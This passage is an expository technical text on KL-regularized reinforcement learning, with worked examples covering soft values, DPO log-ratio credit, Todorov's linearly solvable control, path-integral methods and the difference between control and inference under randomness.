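The agent gets no immediate reward for the first letter, so that letter's Q is the V of the history it leads to, which is 0 for A and ln 3 for B. At the start, V = ln(½ · 1 + ½ · 3) = ln 2, and the agent picks B with probability ½ · 3/2 = 3/4. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives BB a probability of 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8 and each of the other strings 1/8. Tilting the four strings directly gives the same result, since their weights have the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 5.

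The starting value should equal expected reward minus KL. The expected reward is 5/8 · ln 5 = 1.006, and the total KL was 0.313 nats, so the difference is 0.693, which is ln 2.

The base policy scores ¼ · ln 5 = 0.402. Its loss of 0.291 equals its KL divergence from the new policy, the opposite-direction divergence we calculated earlier. An agent that followed the ordinary Bellman equation would always write BB. It would earn the full 1.609 but diverge from the base by ln 4 = 1.386 nats, so at this penalty it would score 0.223, less than the base policy.

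### Log-ratios as credit for single tokens

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula gives

β ln( π*(a|h) / π₀(a|h) ) = Q(h,a) − V(h).

The right side is the *soft advantage* of action a, the amount by which its Q exceeds the soft value of the history. With deterministic transitions, it equals r + V(h′) − V(h), the immediate reward plus the resulting change in soft value. If the new model is optimal for the reward, anyone with both models can compute a token's soft advantage from its probabilities under the two models.

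In the example, a first letter B earns no reward itself, but it has an advantage of ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 because it makes BB possible. A second B adds 0.51. In the string BA, which earns nothing, the first letter still has an advantage of 0.41, and the second has −1.10. A trainer who saw only the final reward could not tell from this one string that the second letter was the mistake. The advantages in a string add up to its reward minus V(h₀), which is 0.92 for BB and −0.69 for BA.

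If an unfinished response has received no reward yet, β times the sum of its log-ratios equals its soft value minus V(h₀). *TreeBoN* (2024) therefore uses partial sums of log-ratios to choose which unfinished responses to continue in a search.

Under the new policy, the average soft advantage at a history is β times the per-step KL rather than zero, which is 0.131 at the first letter. Under the base policy, it is −β times the KL in the opposite direction, or −0.144 at the first letter. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. During training, even the preferred responses often become less likely, which Rafailov and colleagues explain using the negative average. Developers commonly fine-tune the base model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the base model,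 and their average log-ratio has to fall below zero as the new policy moves away.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether log-ratios assign credit sensibly in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with DPO on comparisons between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens with the two errors, though the training data had never marked individual tokens. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples.

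By the trajectory formula, β ln P*(τ) equals R(τ) + β ln P₀(τ) minus a constant, so searching for the most likely response under the new policy means searching for a high reward with a bonus for being likely under the base policy. In the researchers' test, a search that kept five candidate summaries at a time raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the researchers take as a sign of over-optimizing the learned reward.

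One limit to reading log-ratios as credit is that any policy π that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the base π₀ is optimal for some reward. If each token's reward is β ln(π/π₀), the recursion gives V = 0 everywhere, and π is the solution. A log-ratio is therefore always a soft advantage for some reward, but a badly trained model's log-ratios are advantages for a reward that nobody intended.

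We also can't tell from the log-ratios when the reward arrived. We could give a reward of ln 3 for a first B, then ln 5 − ln 3 for a second B or −ln 3 for an A after it. Each string's total reward and the best policy would stay the same. This is a case of *potential-based reward shaping*, in which designers add the change in some function of the state to each step's reward.

A log-ratio between two arbitrary distributions need not measure credit. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines scores that compare a model's probability for a token when it has a helpful hint with its probability when it has a misleading one. Such a score would rank tokens correctly if the two distributions were the model's true next-token distributions given eventual success and eventual failure, but hints written in ordinary prose may not produce those distributions.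 On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a random correct response had a higher average token score than a random incorrect one 50.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.505), which is about chance. Five ways of adding the token scores to training gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on the final outcome alone.

The idea worked much better on biology questions, where a different model's hint was simply the correct answer. On these questions, the scores had AUCs of 0.813 to 0.924, and accuracy rose by about 27 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking that a score separates good responses from bad ones before using it to train individual tokens.

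### The value of a prefix as an average over continuations

When the reward arrives only at the end and transitions are deterministic, we can write V without any recursion. Before the end, Q(h,a) = V(h′), so the second line of the recursion becomes

exp(V(h)/β) = Σₐ π₀(a|h) · exp(V(h′)/β).

(This equation is linear in exp(V/β), which makes some control problems much easier to solve.) Applying it repeatedly until the end of the response gives

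V(h) = β ln E_π₀[ exp(R/β) | h ].

We can estimate V by letting the base model finish the response many times, averaging exp(R/β) over the results, taking the log and multiplying by β. After a B in the two-letter example, the base policy's two continuations have exp(R) equal to 5 and 1. These values average 3, so V = ln 3, as before. The estimate requires only the base model, even though V describes the best future policy.

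The average reward under the base policy cannot replace the soft value, as Zhou and colleagues show with a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1, while on the right the base policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The left branch has the higher average reward, 0.1 against 0.05, but an agent that goes right can also change what it does there, and the soft value accounts for this. At β = 0.1, the right branch has a soft value of 0.70, so the best policy multiplies the base odds of going right by about 400. If β is above roughly 0.73, the KL penalty for changing the later choice is too large, and the left branch is better.

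Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict, for each prefix, the distribution of final rewards under the base model. They used soft values computed from these predictions to reweight the next-token probabilities of a larger model, whose weights stayed fixed. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 69.1% to 78.4%, with a KL divergence of 2.65 from the base model. Reweighting by average reward reached nearly the same accuracy, 77.8%, but with a divergence of 6.39. On harder problems with Llama 3.1 8B, soft values gave 46.7% accuracy at a divergence of 8.69, and average rewards gave 45.3% at 26.8. The main advantage of soft values over average rewards was therefore lower divergence. The predicted reward distribution does not depend on β, so one trained predictor works for a range of penalties.

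V is hard to estimate when high rewards are rare, because exp(R/β) weights them so heavily. Suppose the base model solves a problem from some prefix once in a thousand attempts, a solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and β = 0.1. A success then contributes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 to the average and a failure contributes 1. The true average is 23.0, of which successes account for 22.0, so V = 0.1 × ln 23.0 ≈ 0.31.

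If we estimate this V from 100 continuations, there is a 90% chance that none succeeds and the estimate is 0. If exactly one succeeds, the estimate is 0.54. The average estimate would be only about 0.05, since the logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low. This error also distorts the policy. If another token leads to a certain reward of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the base odds of the difficult prefix against it by 8.5, but an estimate of 0 would multiply them by 0.37. Reducing the standard error of the sample average to 10%, which corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in V, would take roughly 90,000 continuations.

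The same difficulty appears in Zhou and colleagues' theory. When the reward is either 0 or 1, their bound on the loss during learning has terms that grow as 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of success from a prefix. For more general rewards, the bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially in 1/β. In the last example, a rare reward of 2 would contribute e²⁰, or about 485 million, to the average, and a developer who had never sampled it would have no evidence that it existed.

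### Very small and very large penalties

As β approaches zero, the largest term dominates the average inside V, so the soft value approaches the maximum over actions that the base policy sometimes takes, and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman recursion over those actions. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limiting policy divides its probability among them in the base policy's proportions. When the reward is 0 or 1, the limiting policy is therefore the base policy conditioned on success. If the base policy succeeds 1% of the time, the limiting policy's KL divergence from it is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

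As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the base policy, and V approaches the average reward that the base policy would earn. The two-letter example, with the reward for BB still at ln 5, shows the range in between:

| β | Probability of BB | Expected reward | Total KL (nats) | V at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.281 | 0.453 | 0.003 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.006 | 0.313 | 0.693 |
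| 0.5 | 0.893 | 1.437 | 0.928 | 0.973 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 1.471 |

The less often the base policy earns the highest reward, R_max, the smaller β must be for the agent to get close to it. Let p be the base policy's probability of earning R_max. A policy that copies only the trajectories that earn R_max has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base policy. The optimal policy does at least as well on the KL-regularized objective, so its expected reward is at least R_max − β ln(1/p). If the only perfect response has 100 tokens, each with base probability one half, then ln(1/p) is about 69 nats. With a reward of 1 for that response and 0 for everything else, the agent will rarely write it unless β is below about 1/69.

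### Regularized Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps, with the states, actions, rewards and transitions introduced at the start. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that the soft recursion belongs to a larger family. At each state, they subtract a penalty Ω(π), which can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, and choose the policy that maximizes

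Σₐ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)).

The maximum of this expression, as a function of the Q values, is the *convex conjugate* of Ω, and it replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation. If Ω is the KL divergence from a base policy, the conjugate is the log of the base average of exp(Q), which is our recursion with β = 1. If Ω is the negative entropy, the weighted average becomes a plain sum. If Ω is the negative Tsallis entropy, the policy can give poor actions zero probability, whereas a KL penalty only makes them rarer.

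Like the maximum, the new operation never gives a lower result when any Q rises, and adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to the result. With a discount factor γ below 1, which Geist and colleagues assume throughout, each pass of the recursion shrinks the difference between two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated passes therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess, and there is exactly one best regularized policy. Finite episodes don't need this argument, because the recursion starts at the end of the episode, where V is known. For endless tasks without discounting, *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) defines a similar operation, with a log-ratio penalty relative to a baseline policy.

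Geist and colleagues also bound the reward lost to regularization. If the penalty at each step lies between L and U, the best regularized policy earns at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) less than the best unregularized one. For the KL penalty, L is 0 and U is β ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the base policy's smallest action probability. If a language model gives its least likely token a probability of one in a million, U is 13.8β, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 1,380β. This is too loose to be much use for text. The bound R_max − β ln(1/p) is usually far tighter for a single response.

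They then examine the effect of small errors in the values at each pass, which any algorithm that uses a neural network will make. Their bound on the resulting loss is the same as for ordinary dynamic programming. The theory therefore justifies using a soft recursion but, as they acknowledge, doesn't explain why regularized algorithms often work better in experiments.

The second half of their paper penalizes divergence from the policy of the previous iteration instead of a fixed one. This slows each change without limiting the total. Suppose we solve the two-letter problem with β = 1, make the solution the new base policy, and solve again. Each round multiplies the weight on BB by 5, so after two rounds its probability is 25/28, or 0.893, the same as after a single round with β = 0.5. After ten rounds the policy is the same as after a single round with β = 0.1, and it produces BB almost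 every time.

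## Linearly solvable Markov decision processes

When a language model's only reward comes at the end of its response, the soft Bellman recursion is linear in exp(V/β). A random environment usually makes the recursion nonlinear, because exponentiating the average of V inside Q gives a geometric mean of exp(V/β). In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov described a class of control problems that can include randomness and still lead to a linear equation.

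### Choosing the next state directly

In Todorov's model, the agent, or *controller*, has no list of actions such as "left" or "heater on". In each state x, it directly chooses the probability u(x′|x) of each possible next state x′. The *passive dynamics* p(x′|x) are the probabilities that apply when the system is left alone, for instance a random walk on a map. They take the place of the base policy, and the cost of a step is

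q(x) + D( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. The controller may not use a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to a distant goal.

Todorov interprets the KL term as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price of ln(u/p) for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. It pays 0.69 if it made that state twice as likely as under p, and collects 0.69 if it made the state half as likely. The average payment is the KL divergence.

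Control theorists usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. The *cost-to-go* v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x onward. If the reward is −q and β = 1, then v = −V. For any other β, we divide the state costs by β first.

### The linear equation

The Bellman equation for this problem is

v(x) = q(x) + min_u Σ u(x′|x) · [ ln( u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ) + v(x′) ].

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, simplifies it by defining the *desirability* of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. In each state, the minimization is the single choice solved in the previous section, with the passive dynamics as the base distribution and −v(x′) as the reward for reaching x′. The solution is the tilted distribution

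u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / G(x),

where G(x) is the sum of the products p(x′|x)·z(x′). The minimum is −ln G(x), so v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x). Changing the signs and exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′).

A state's desirability is therefore the average desirability of its successors under the passive dynamics, multiplied by a factor that depends on the state's cost. The minimum and the logarithm no longer appear, so a problem with n states becomes n linear equations.

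### A three-state example

Suppose a controller has to get from state 1 through state 2 to a goal. Each step from state 1 or 2 has cost ln 2, and the goal has cost 0. Under the passive dynamics, state 1 leads to state 1 or 2, and state 2 leads to state 1 or the goal, each with probability 1/2.

The goal has cost-to-go 0 and so desirability 1. Since exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, the other two equations are

z(1) = ½ · ( ½·z(1) + ½·z(2) )

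z(2) = ½ · ( ½·z(1) + ½ ).

The first equation gives z(2) = 3·z(1). Substituting this into the second gives z(1) = 1/11 and z(2) = 3/11. The two passive moves from each state are equally likely, so the controller chooses between them in proportion to the desirabilities of the states they lead to. From state 1, it moves forward with probability 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4. From state 2, it moves forward with probability 11/(1 + 11) = 11/12.

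The cost-to-go from state 1 is ln 11 ≈ 2.40. Other policies starting there cost more:

| Policy | Expected steps | State cost | Total KL (nats) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | 6 | 4.16 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Always forward | 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Optimal | 2.55 | 1.76 | 0.63 | 2.40 |

The optimal controller takes about half a step more than the direct route but diverges by less than half as much.

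### Goals, deadlines and endless tasks

This example is a *first-exit* problem, which ends when the system reaches a terminal state. Such a problem requires solving only one system of linear equations. Each round of *policy iteration*, a standard method for ordinary Markov decision processes, solves a linear system of the same size to evaluate a policy and then improves the policy. Todorov therefore counts the work as half of one such round.

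We can also start with z = 1 everywhere and apply the right side of the equation repeatedly. For state 1, this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.156, 0.117 and 0.102, approaching 1/11 ≈ 0.091. These intermediate values are exact for *finite-horizon* problems, which end after a fixed number of steps. For example, 0.25 is the desirability of state 1 with two steps left and no penalty for missing the goal. The finite-horizon equation has z at time t on the left and z at time t + 1 on the right.

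A task with no end can have infinite total cost, so its controller minimizes the average cost per step, c. Todorov shows that the equation becomes

exp(−c) · z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′).

Now z is an *eigenvector*, a list of numbers that a matrix only rescales, and exp(−c) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose the passive dynamics always lead to one of two states with equal probability, and the first state has a cost of ln 2 while the second has none. The matrix has rows (1/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). Its largest eigenvalue is 3/4, and the second state is twice as desirable as the first. The controller therefore picks the second state two-thirds of the time, and its average cost is ln(4/3) = 0.288, compared with 0.347 under the passive dynamics.

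Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, apply this case to state costs that change unpredictably, as when a tracker follows a moving target. Their controller occasionally solves the eigenvector problem for the average of all state costs seen so far. The gap between its average cost and that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight from a broad class shrinks to zero over time.

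A discount factor α makes the equation nonlinear because it raises the desirabilities z(x′) on the right-hand side to the power α. Todorov found that repeated substitution still converged quickly in practice.

The linear method also approximately solves problems with no KL cost. To find shortest paths in a network, Todorov uses a random walk as the passive dynamics and assigns each step a cost ρ large enough to make the KL cost relatively unimportant. In the three-state example with ρ = 10, v/ρ from state 1 is 2.14, which rounds down to the correct two steps. On a network of 190,914 internet routers with ρ = 40, rounding v/ρ down gave every shortest-path length correctly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming. The method fails when ρ is much larger because the computer can't distinguish exp(−ρ) from zero.

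### Estimating desirability from passive samples

Like the soft value of a prefix, a state's desirability can be written as an average over uncontrolled trajectories:

z(x) = E_p[ exp( −(sum of state costs along the trajectory) ) ],

where each trajectory follows the passive dynamics from x until it reaches a terminal state.

In the three-state example, a passive trajectory of N steps contributes 2⁻ᴺ to the average. The direct route takes two steps and has probability 1/4, so it adds 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Longer routes bring the total to 1/11. With 100 sampled trajectories, the standard error would be about 0.01, or 11% of the true value.

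A year before Todorov's first paper, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* derived a similar formula for systems that move continuously under random noise. The method became known as *path-integral control* because physicists call an average over all possible paths a path integral. To find the best control at a given moment, a computer simulates many uncontrolled trajectories and averages their first random movements, giving more weight to low-cost trajectories.

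Kappen's example is a particle that must pass through one of two slits in a wall. When the wall is far away, the best controller steers toward the middle, and the noise partly determines which slit becomes easier to reach. The controller steers toward one slit only when little time remains.

Sampling uncontrolled trajectories can be very inefficient. In a version with unevenly placed slits, most of them hit the wall, and even 100,000 gave errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost-to-go. Kappen instead sampled around good noise-free routes and weighted the samples to correct for the change. With 100 such trajectories, the largest error was about 0.1. Estimating a soft value by sampling from a base model that rarely succeeds is inefficient for the same reason.

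Todorov's *Z-learning* updates its estimates after every transition rather than after each whole trajectory. After a move from x to x′, it shifts the estimate of z(x) a little toward exp(−q(x))·z(x′). The estimates approach the optimal desirabilities even though the data come from passive behaviour. In grid mazes, Z-learning approached the correct values faster than Q-learning, which estimates a value for every state-action pair. If the data come from any other policy, correcting for the difference requires the passive probabilities.

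### Combining solved problems

Sums of solutions to a linear equation are also solutions. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, uses this to solve new problems without further optimization. The problems must have the same passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, but their final costs can differ. If a new final cost g satisfies

exp(−g) = w₁·exp(−g₁) + w₂·exp(−g₂)

at every terminal state, then z = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ at every other state.

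A corridor has two rooms and an exit at each end. The passive dynamics move left or right with equal probability, and each step costs ln 2. The desirabilities of the left and right rooms are 1/15 and 4/15 if only the right exit is usable, and 4/15 and 1/15 if only the left exit is usable. If both exits are usable but leaving by the left one costs ln 4, the left exit has desirability 1/4, so we add a quarter of the second solution to the first and get 2/15 and 17/60.

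The new controller is a mixture of the old ones, with weights proportional to w₁·z₁(x) and w₂·z₂(x). In the left room, each old controller has a weight of 1/2. In the right room, the one that heads for the right exit has a weight of 16/17. Todorov tried the method on a simulated arm with about 20 million discrete states. Mixing the controllers for two targets produced a controller that chose a target during the movement and could switch if something knocked the arm off course.

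The combined final cost is low wherever at least one of the original costs is low, so meeting either goal is enough. The method therefore can't combine a fast controller with a careful one to produce a controller that is both.

### The cost of full control

The linear equation requires that the controller can freely set the next-state probabilities, within what the passive dynamics allow. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, illustrate how this requirement can fail with a car climbing a hill in wind and rain. If the weather is part of the state, the linear solution makes helpful weather more likely, but the driver cannot control the weather.

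The error can be large. Suppose wind alone determines whether state 2 in the three-state example leads to the goal or back to state 1. The controller can't change those odds, so v(2) = ln 2 + ½·v(1), or, in terms of desirability, z(2) = ½·√z(1). The square root makes the equation nonlinear. Solving it gives z(1) = 1/36, so the true cost-to-go from state 1 is ln 36 ≈ 3.58, whereas the linear equation gives 2.40.

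Continuous systems have a related restriction. The controller can push the system but can't otherwise reshape the noise. With noise of amplitude σ, a push of size u lasting a short time h has a KL cost of h·u²/(2σ²). Halving the noise therefore quadruples the KL cost of the same push, which is easier to detect against weaker noise. An engineer may want a low control cost in a system with little noise, but the linear equation doesn't allow the control cost and the noise level to be set separately. Raising the state costs partly compensates.

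Noise and control must also act in the same directions. If a motor changes only an object's velocity, random disturbances may change the velocity but can't directly move the object sideways. Todorov considered this a more serious limitation than using KL divergence as the control cost.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Bušić and Meyn divide the state into a part that the controller influences and a part that changes randomly with fixed probabilities. These fixed probabilities cancel from the KL cost, and the controller tilts its choices by values averaged over the possible random changes. The eigenvector method no longer works, so they multiply the reward by a weight and start with the weight at zero, where the passive dynamics are optimal. They then use a differential equation to follow the solution as the weight rises. This takes more computation but gives the best controller for a range of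 weights. An example with more than 1,000 states took less than an hour on a laptop.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, keep the equation linear but replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence and penalize or reward variability in the total cost. KL control is the risk-neutral case. The controller still chooses the next-state probabilities directly, so this extension doesn't solve the weather problem. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) instead uses separate KL penalties for changes to the policy and to the transitions. It interprets the changed transitions as optimism or pessimism about the environment, which need not correspond to anything the controller can do.

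Some recent reinforcement learning research defines the passive dynamics through a default policy over ordinary actions. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this definition to describe how states are connected and the cost of moving between them. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has a default policy, but assumes that some policy over actions can produce the optimal transitions. This assumption can fail in a stochastic environment.

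*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) reviews the history of path-integral methods and concludes that nobody has satisfactorily removed the restriction to problems with a linear equation. Engineers still use the methods on other problems, through approximations that lack the same guarantee of optimality. One group controlled a real four-legged robot at 100 updates per second, running 30 to 50 simulations for each update. The robot climbed onto a box nearly as tall as itself, sometimes using its body for support.

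### From physics to text

The logarithmic substitution is older than both path-integral control and Todorov's discrete model. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger and credits Fleming with first using it in control theory, in 1978. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) brought the two approaches together under the name *KL control* in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. In their formulation, the controller chooses a distribution over whole trajectories, which turns control into probabilistic inference.

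In one of their examples, two hunters on a grid can each catch a hare alone or work together to catch a more valuable stag. When the KL cost is high relative to the reward, each hunter goes for a hare. When the KL cost is relatively low, they cooperate. Neuroscientists have also adopted the linear model, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how it is used to model biological decision making.

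Jaques and others (2017) brought KL control to sequence models. They first trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while penalizing its KL divergence from the original network. Ziegler and others (2019) applied the same kind of penalty to a language model.

Text generation satisfies Todorov's assumptions better than most physical systems. Each token leads to one next state, so choosing token probabilities is the same as choosing next-state probabilities. The base model provides the passive dynamics. All the randomness comes from sampling tokens, and training changes the probabilities they are sampled from, so noise and control enter in the same place. Responses end, and their rewards usually aren't discounted. But there are far too many prefixes to compute the desirability of each one, so developers have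 to estimate it.

Solutions can in principle be combined. Suppose two models start from the same base, and each is optimal for its own reward with the same β. Choosing one at random to write the whole response is then optimal for a combined reward R with exp(R/β) = w₁·exp(R₁/β) + w₂·exp(R₂/β), if the probabilities of choosing each model match the weights w₁ and w₂. Like the two-exit controller, this gives a response suited to one reward or the other, but not necessarily to both.

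Todorov's model stops fitting when the language model calls a tool or waits for a person's reply, because the next state then depends partly on text whose probabilities the language model can't set.

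## Reinforcement learning as inference, and what a random environment changes

The tilted distribution has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, which multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalizes. Researchers have used this resemblance to treat control as inference, where they assume that the agent did well and infer which actions it probably took. This gives the same policy as KL-regularized control when a language model writes alone, but the two policies can be very different when the environment is random.

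### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ to each step of a trajectory. The step counts as "optimal" if Oₜ = 1, which has probability

P(Oₜ = 1 | hₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(hₜ,aₜ)/β).

A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. If the only reward comes at the end, we can meet this condition by subtracting the maximum reward from it, which doesn't change the best policy.

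We assume that every step was optimal, although O is never observed, and apply Bayes' theorem. The base policy and the environment determine the prior P₀(τ), and the posterior probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to P₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β).

In the two-letter example, BB had a reward of ln 5, the other strings had 0, and β was 1. Subtracting ln 5 from every reward makes the chance of O = 1 equal to 1 for BB and 1/5 for any other string. A program could therefore sample strings from the base policy, keep every BB, and keep one in five of the rest. It would keep 40% of its samples, and 5/8 of those would be BB, as in the solution we found earlier.

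To get a policy for each step, let the *backward message* m(h) be the probability that all remaining steps are optimal if the base policy continues from history h. It is 1 at the end of the episode, and before that

m(h,a) = exp(r(h,a)/β) · E[m(h′)]

m(h) = Σₐ π₀(a|h) · m(h,a).

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of action a is π₀(a|h) · m(h,a)/m(h). In the example, m is 0.2 after an A and 0.6 after a B, so the first letter is B with probability 0.6/0.8 = 3/4.

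We define Q as β ln m(h,a) and V as β ln m(h). If transitions are deterministic, the two lines above become the soft Bellman recursion.

Levine's tutorial credits Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart with earlier versions of the idea. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar had already used a "task variable" with probability exp(−cost) and studied the posterior assuming success.

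### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this view to language models. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty is then *variational inference*, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior. To see this, divide the rewritten objective from our one-step solution by β:

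J(π)/β = ln Z − D(π‖π*).

If rewards are shifted to be at most zero, Z is the probability that O = 1 under the base model. The divergence can't be negative, so J/β is a lower bound on log Z. Raising J brings π closer to the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of KL-penalized training to matching a distribution rather than maximizing reward. Maximizing reward alone favors a model that writes only its highest-scoring response, and they cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and code generation. They also cite generative distributional control, which trains a model to match a target distribution without maximizing reward and gets comparable results.

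This argument is weaker now than in 2022, because developers have since trained strong models on checkable tasks without a KL penalty. One can also object that a model loses little by always giving the same response if that response really is the best one, and that developers who want variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution shows the model's uncertainty and that a model's single most probable output is often poor, though this reply is weaker when the reward is accurate.

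The reward acts as evidence, and β controls its strength. In one example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the posterior is exactly the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the evidence factor is the probability that the text is inoffensive, squared, as if two independent judges had both passed it. With β = 0.1, the probability is raised to the tenth power, as if ten judges had. Most reward models give scores that aren't log-probabilities of any event, so a developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data and a model of how they arose would determine it.

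A strict rule avoids this problem. If the model must never curse, the evidence factor is 1 for responses without curse words and 0 for responses with them, whatever the value of β.

The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for reaching it, and leaves the objective and its optimum unchanged. A developer can test a target before training by filtering the base model's samples, as in the two-letter example. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on training settings.

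Training that stops early doesn't reach the posterior, and it may not reach a posterior for weaker evidence either. Suppose training in the two-letter example has corrected the second letter but not yet the first. The model still starts with A or B equally often, then follows a B with another B five times in six. It scores 0.549, while the posterior scores 0.693, and the difference of 0.144 nats is the model's divergence from the posterior. The model writes BA with probability 1/12 and AA with probability 1/4, although both have zero reward. Tilting preserves the base proportions of strings with equal rewards, so no value of β produces this model. The result therefore also depends on how the optimizer works and when it stops.

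### When luck looks like choice

The messages average over chance before we take the logarithm. With random transitions, conditioning on optimality therefore gives

Q(h,a) = r(h,a) + β ln E[exp(V(h′)/β)],

whereas KL-regularized control uses

Q(h,a) = r(h,a) + E[V(h′)].

The conditioning value is never lower than the control value for the same V, and a single very good outcome can dominate it.

Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The base policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble's expected reward is 1, so control prefers the safe option by e²/e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. Conditioning compares e² = 7.39 with 0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9 = 2,203.5, so it prefers the gamble by about 298 to 1. In the real environment, the policies perform as follows:

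| Policy | Chance of gambling | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Control | 26.9% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| Conditioning | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The conditioned policy does worse than the base policy it was meant to improve, even though the use of Bayes' theorem is correct. Given that a trajectory succeeded by this standard, the agent probably gambled, just as a lottery winner certainly bought a ticket, but this doesn't mean that gambling was a good choice.

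The posterior changes the odds of the gamble as well as the policy. Among its trajectories that gamble, 99.96% win. Levine explains that conditioning lets the agent alter the environment's transitions, subject to a penalty. Making a one-in-ten win certain incurs a penalty of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so at β = 1 the gamble seems to be worth about 10 − 2.3 = 7.7, even though the real agent can't change the odds.

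Conditioning would still favor the gamble if it won only one time in 3,000, even though its expected reward exceeds 2 only if it wins more than one time in five. Conditioning also gives bad outcomes little weight. If losing gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, conditioning would still favor the gamble by 298 to 1.

This bias grows as β shrinks. If the later value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, conditioning overestimates its mean by σ²/(2β). With σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.2.

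*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the problem "optimistic inference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature."

The harm is much smaller when each trajectory either succeeds or fails. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) works through a choice between two actions that give a reward of 1 or 0 with different probabilities. If the probabilities of receiving 1 are 0.9 and 0.1, both methods rank the actions correctly, with odds in favor of the better action of 2.23 to 1 under control and 2.17 to 1 under conditioning.

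*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a more general result for policies that imitate the actions in successful trajectories. If success is a yes-or-no event and the imitation is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the old one, even in a random environment. When the improvement is small, the policy has barely changed. For example, with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

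The way a graded reward is converted into success or failure can change which policy is learned. Russo's safe conversion scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled reward. In our example, the safe option would succeed 20% of the time and the gamble 10%, so imitating successes would weight the safe option over the gamble by 2 to 1. Counting only rewards above 5 as successes would produce a policy that always gambles.

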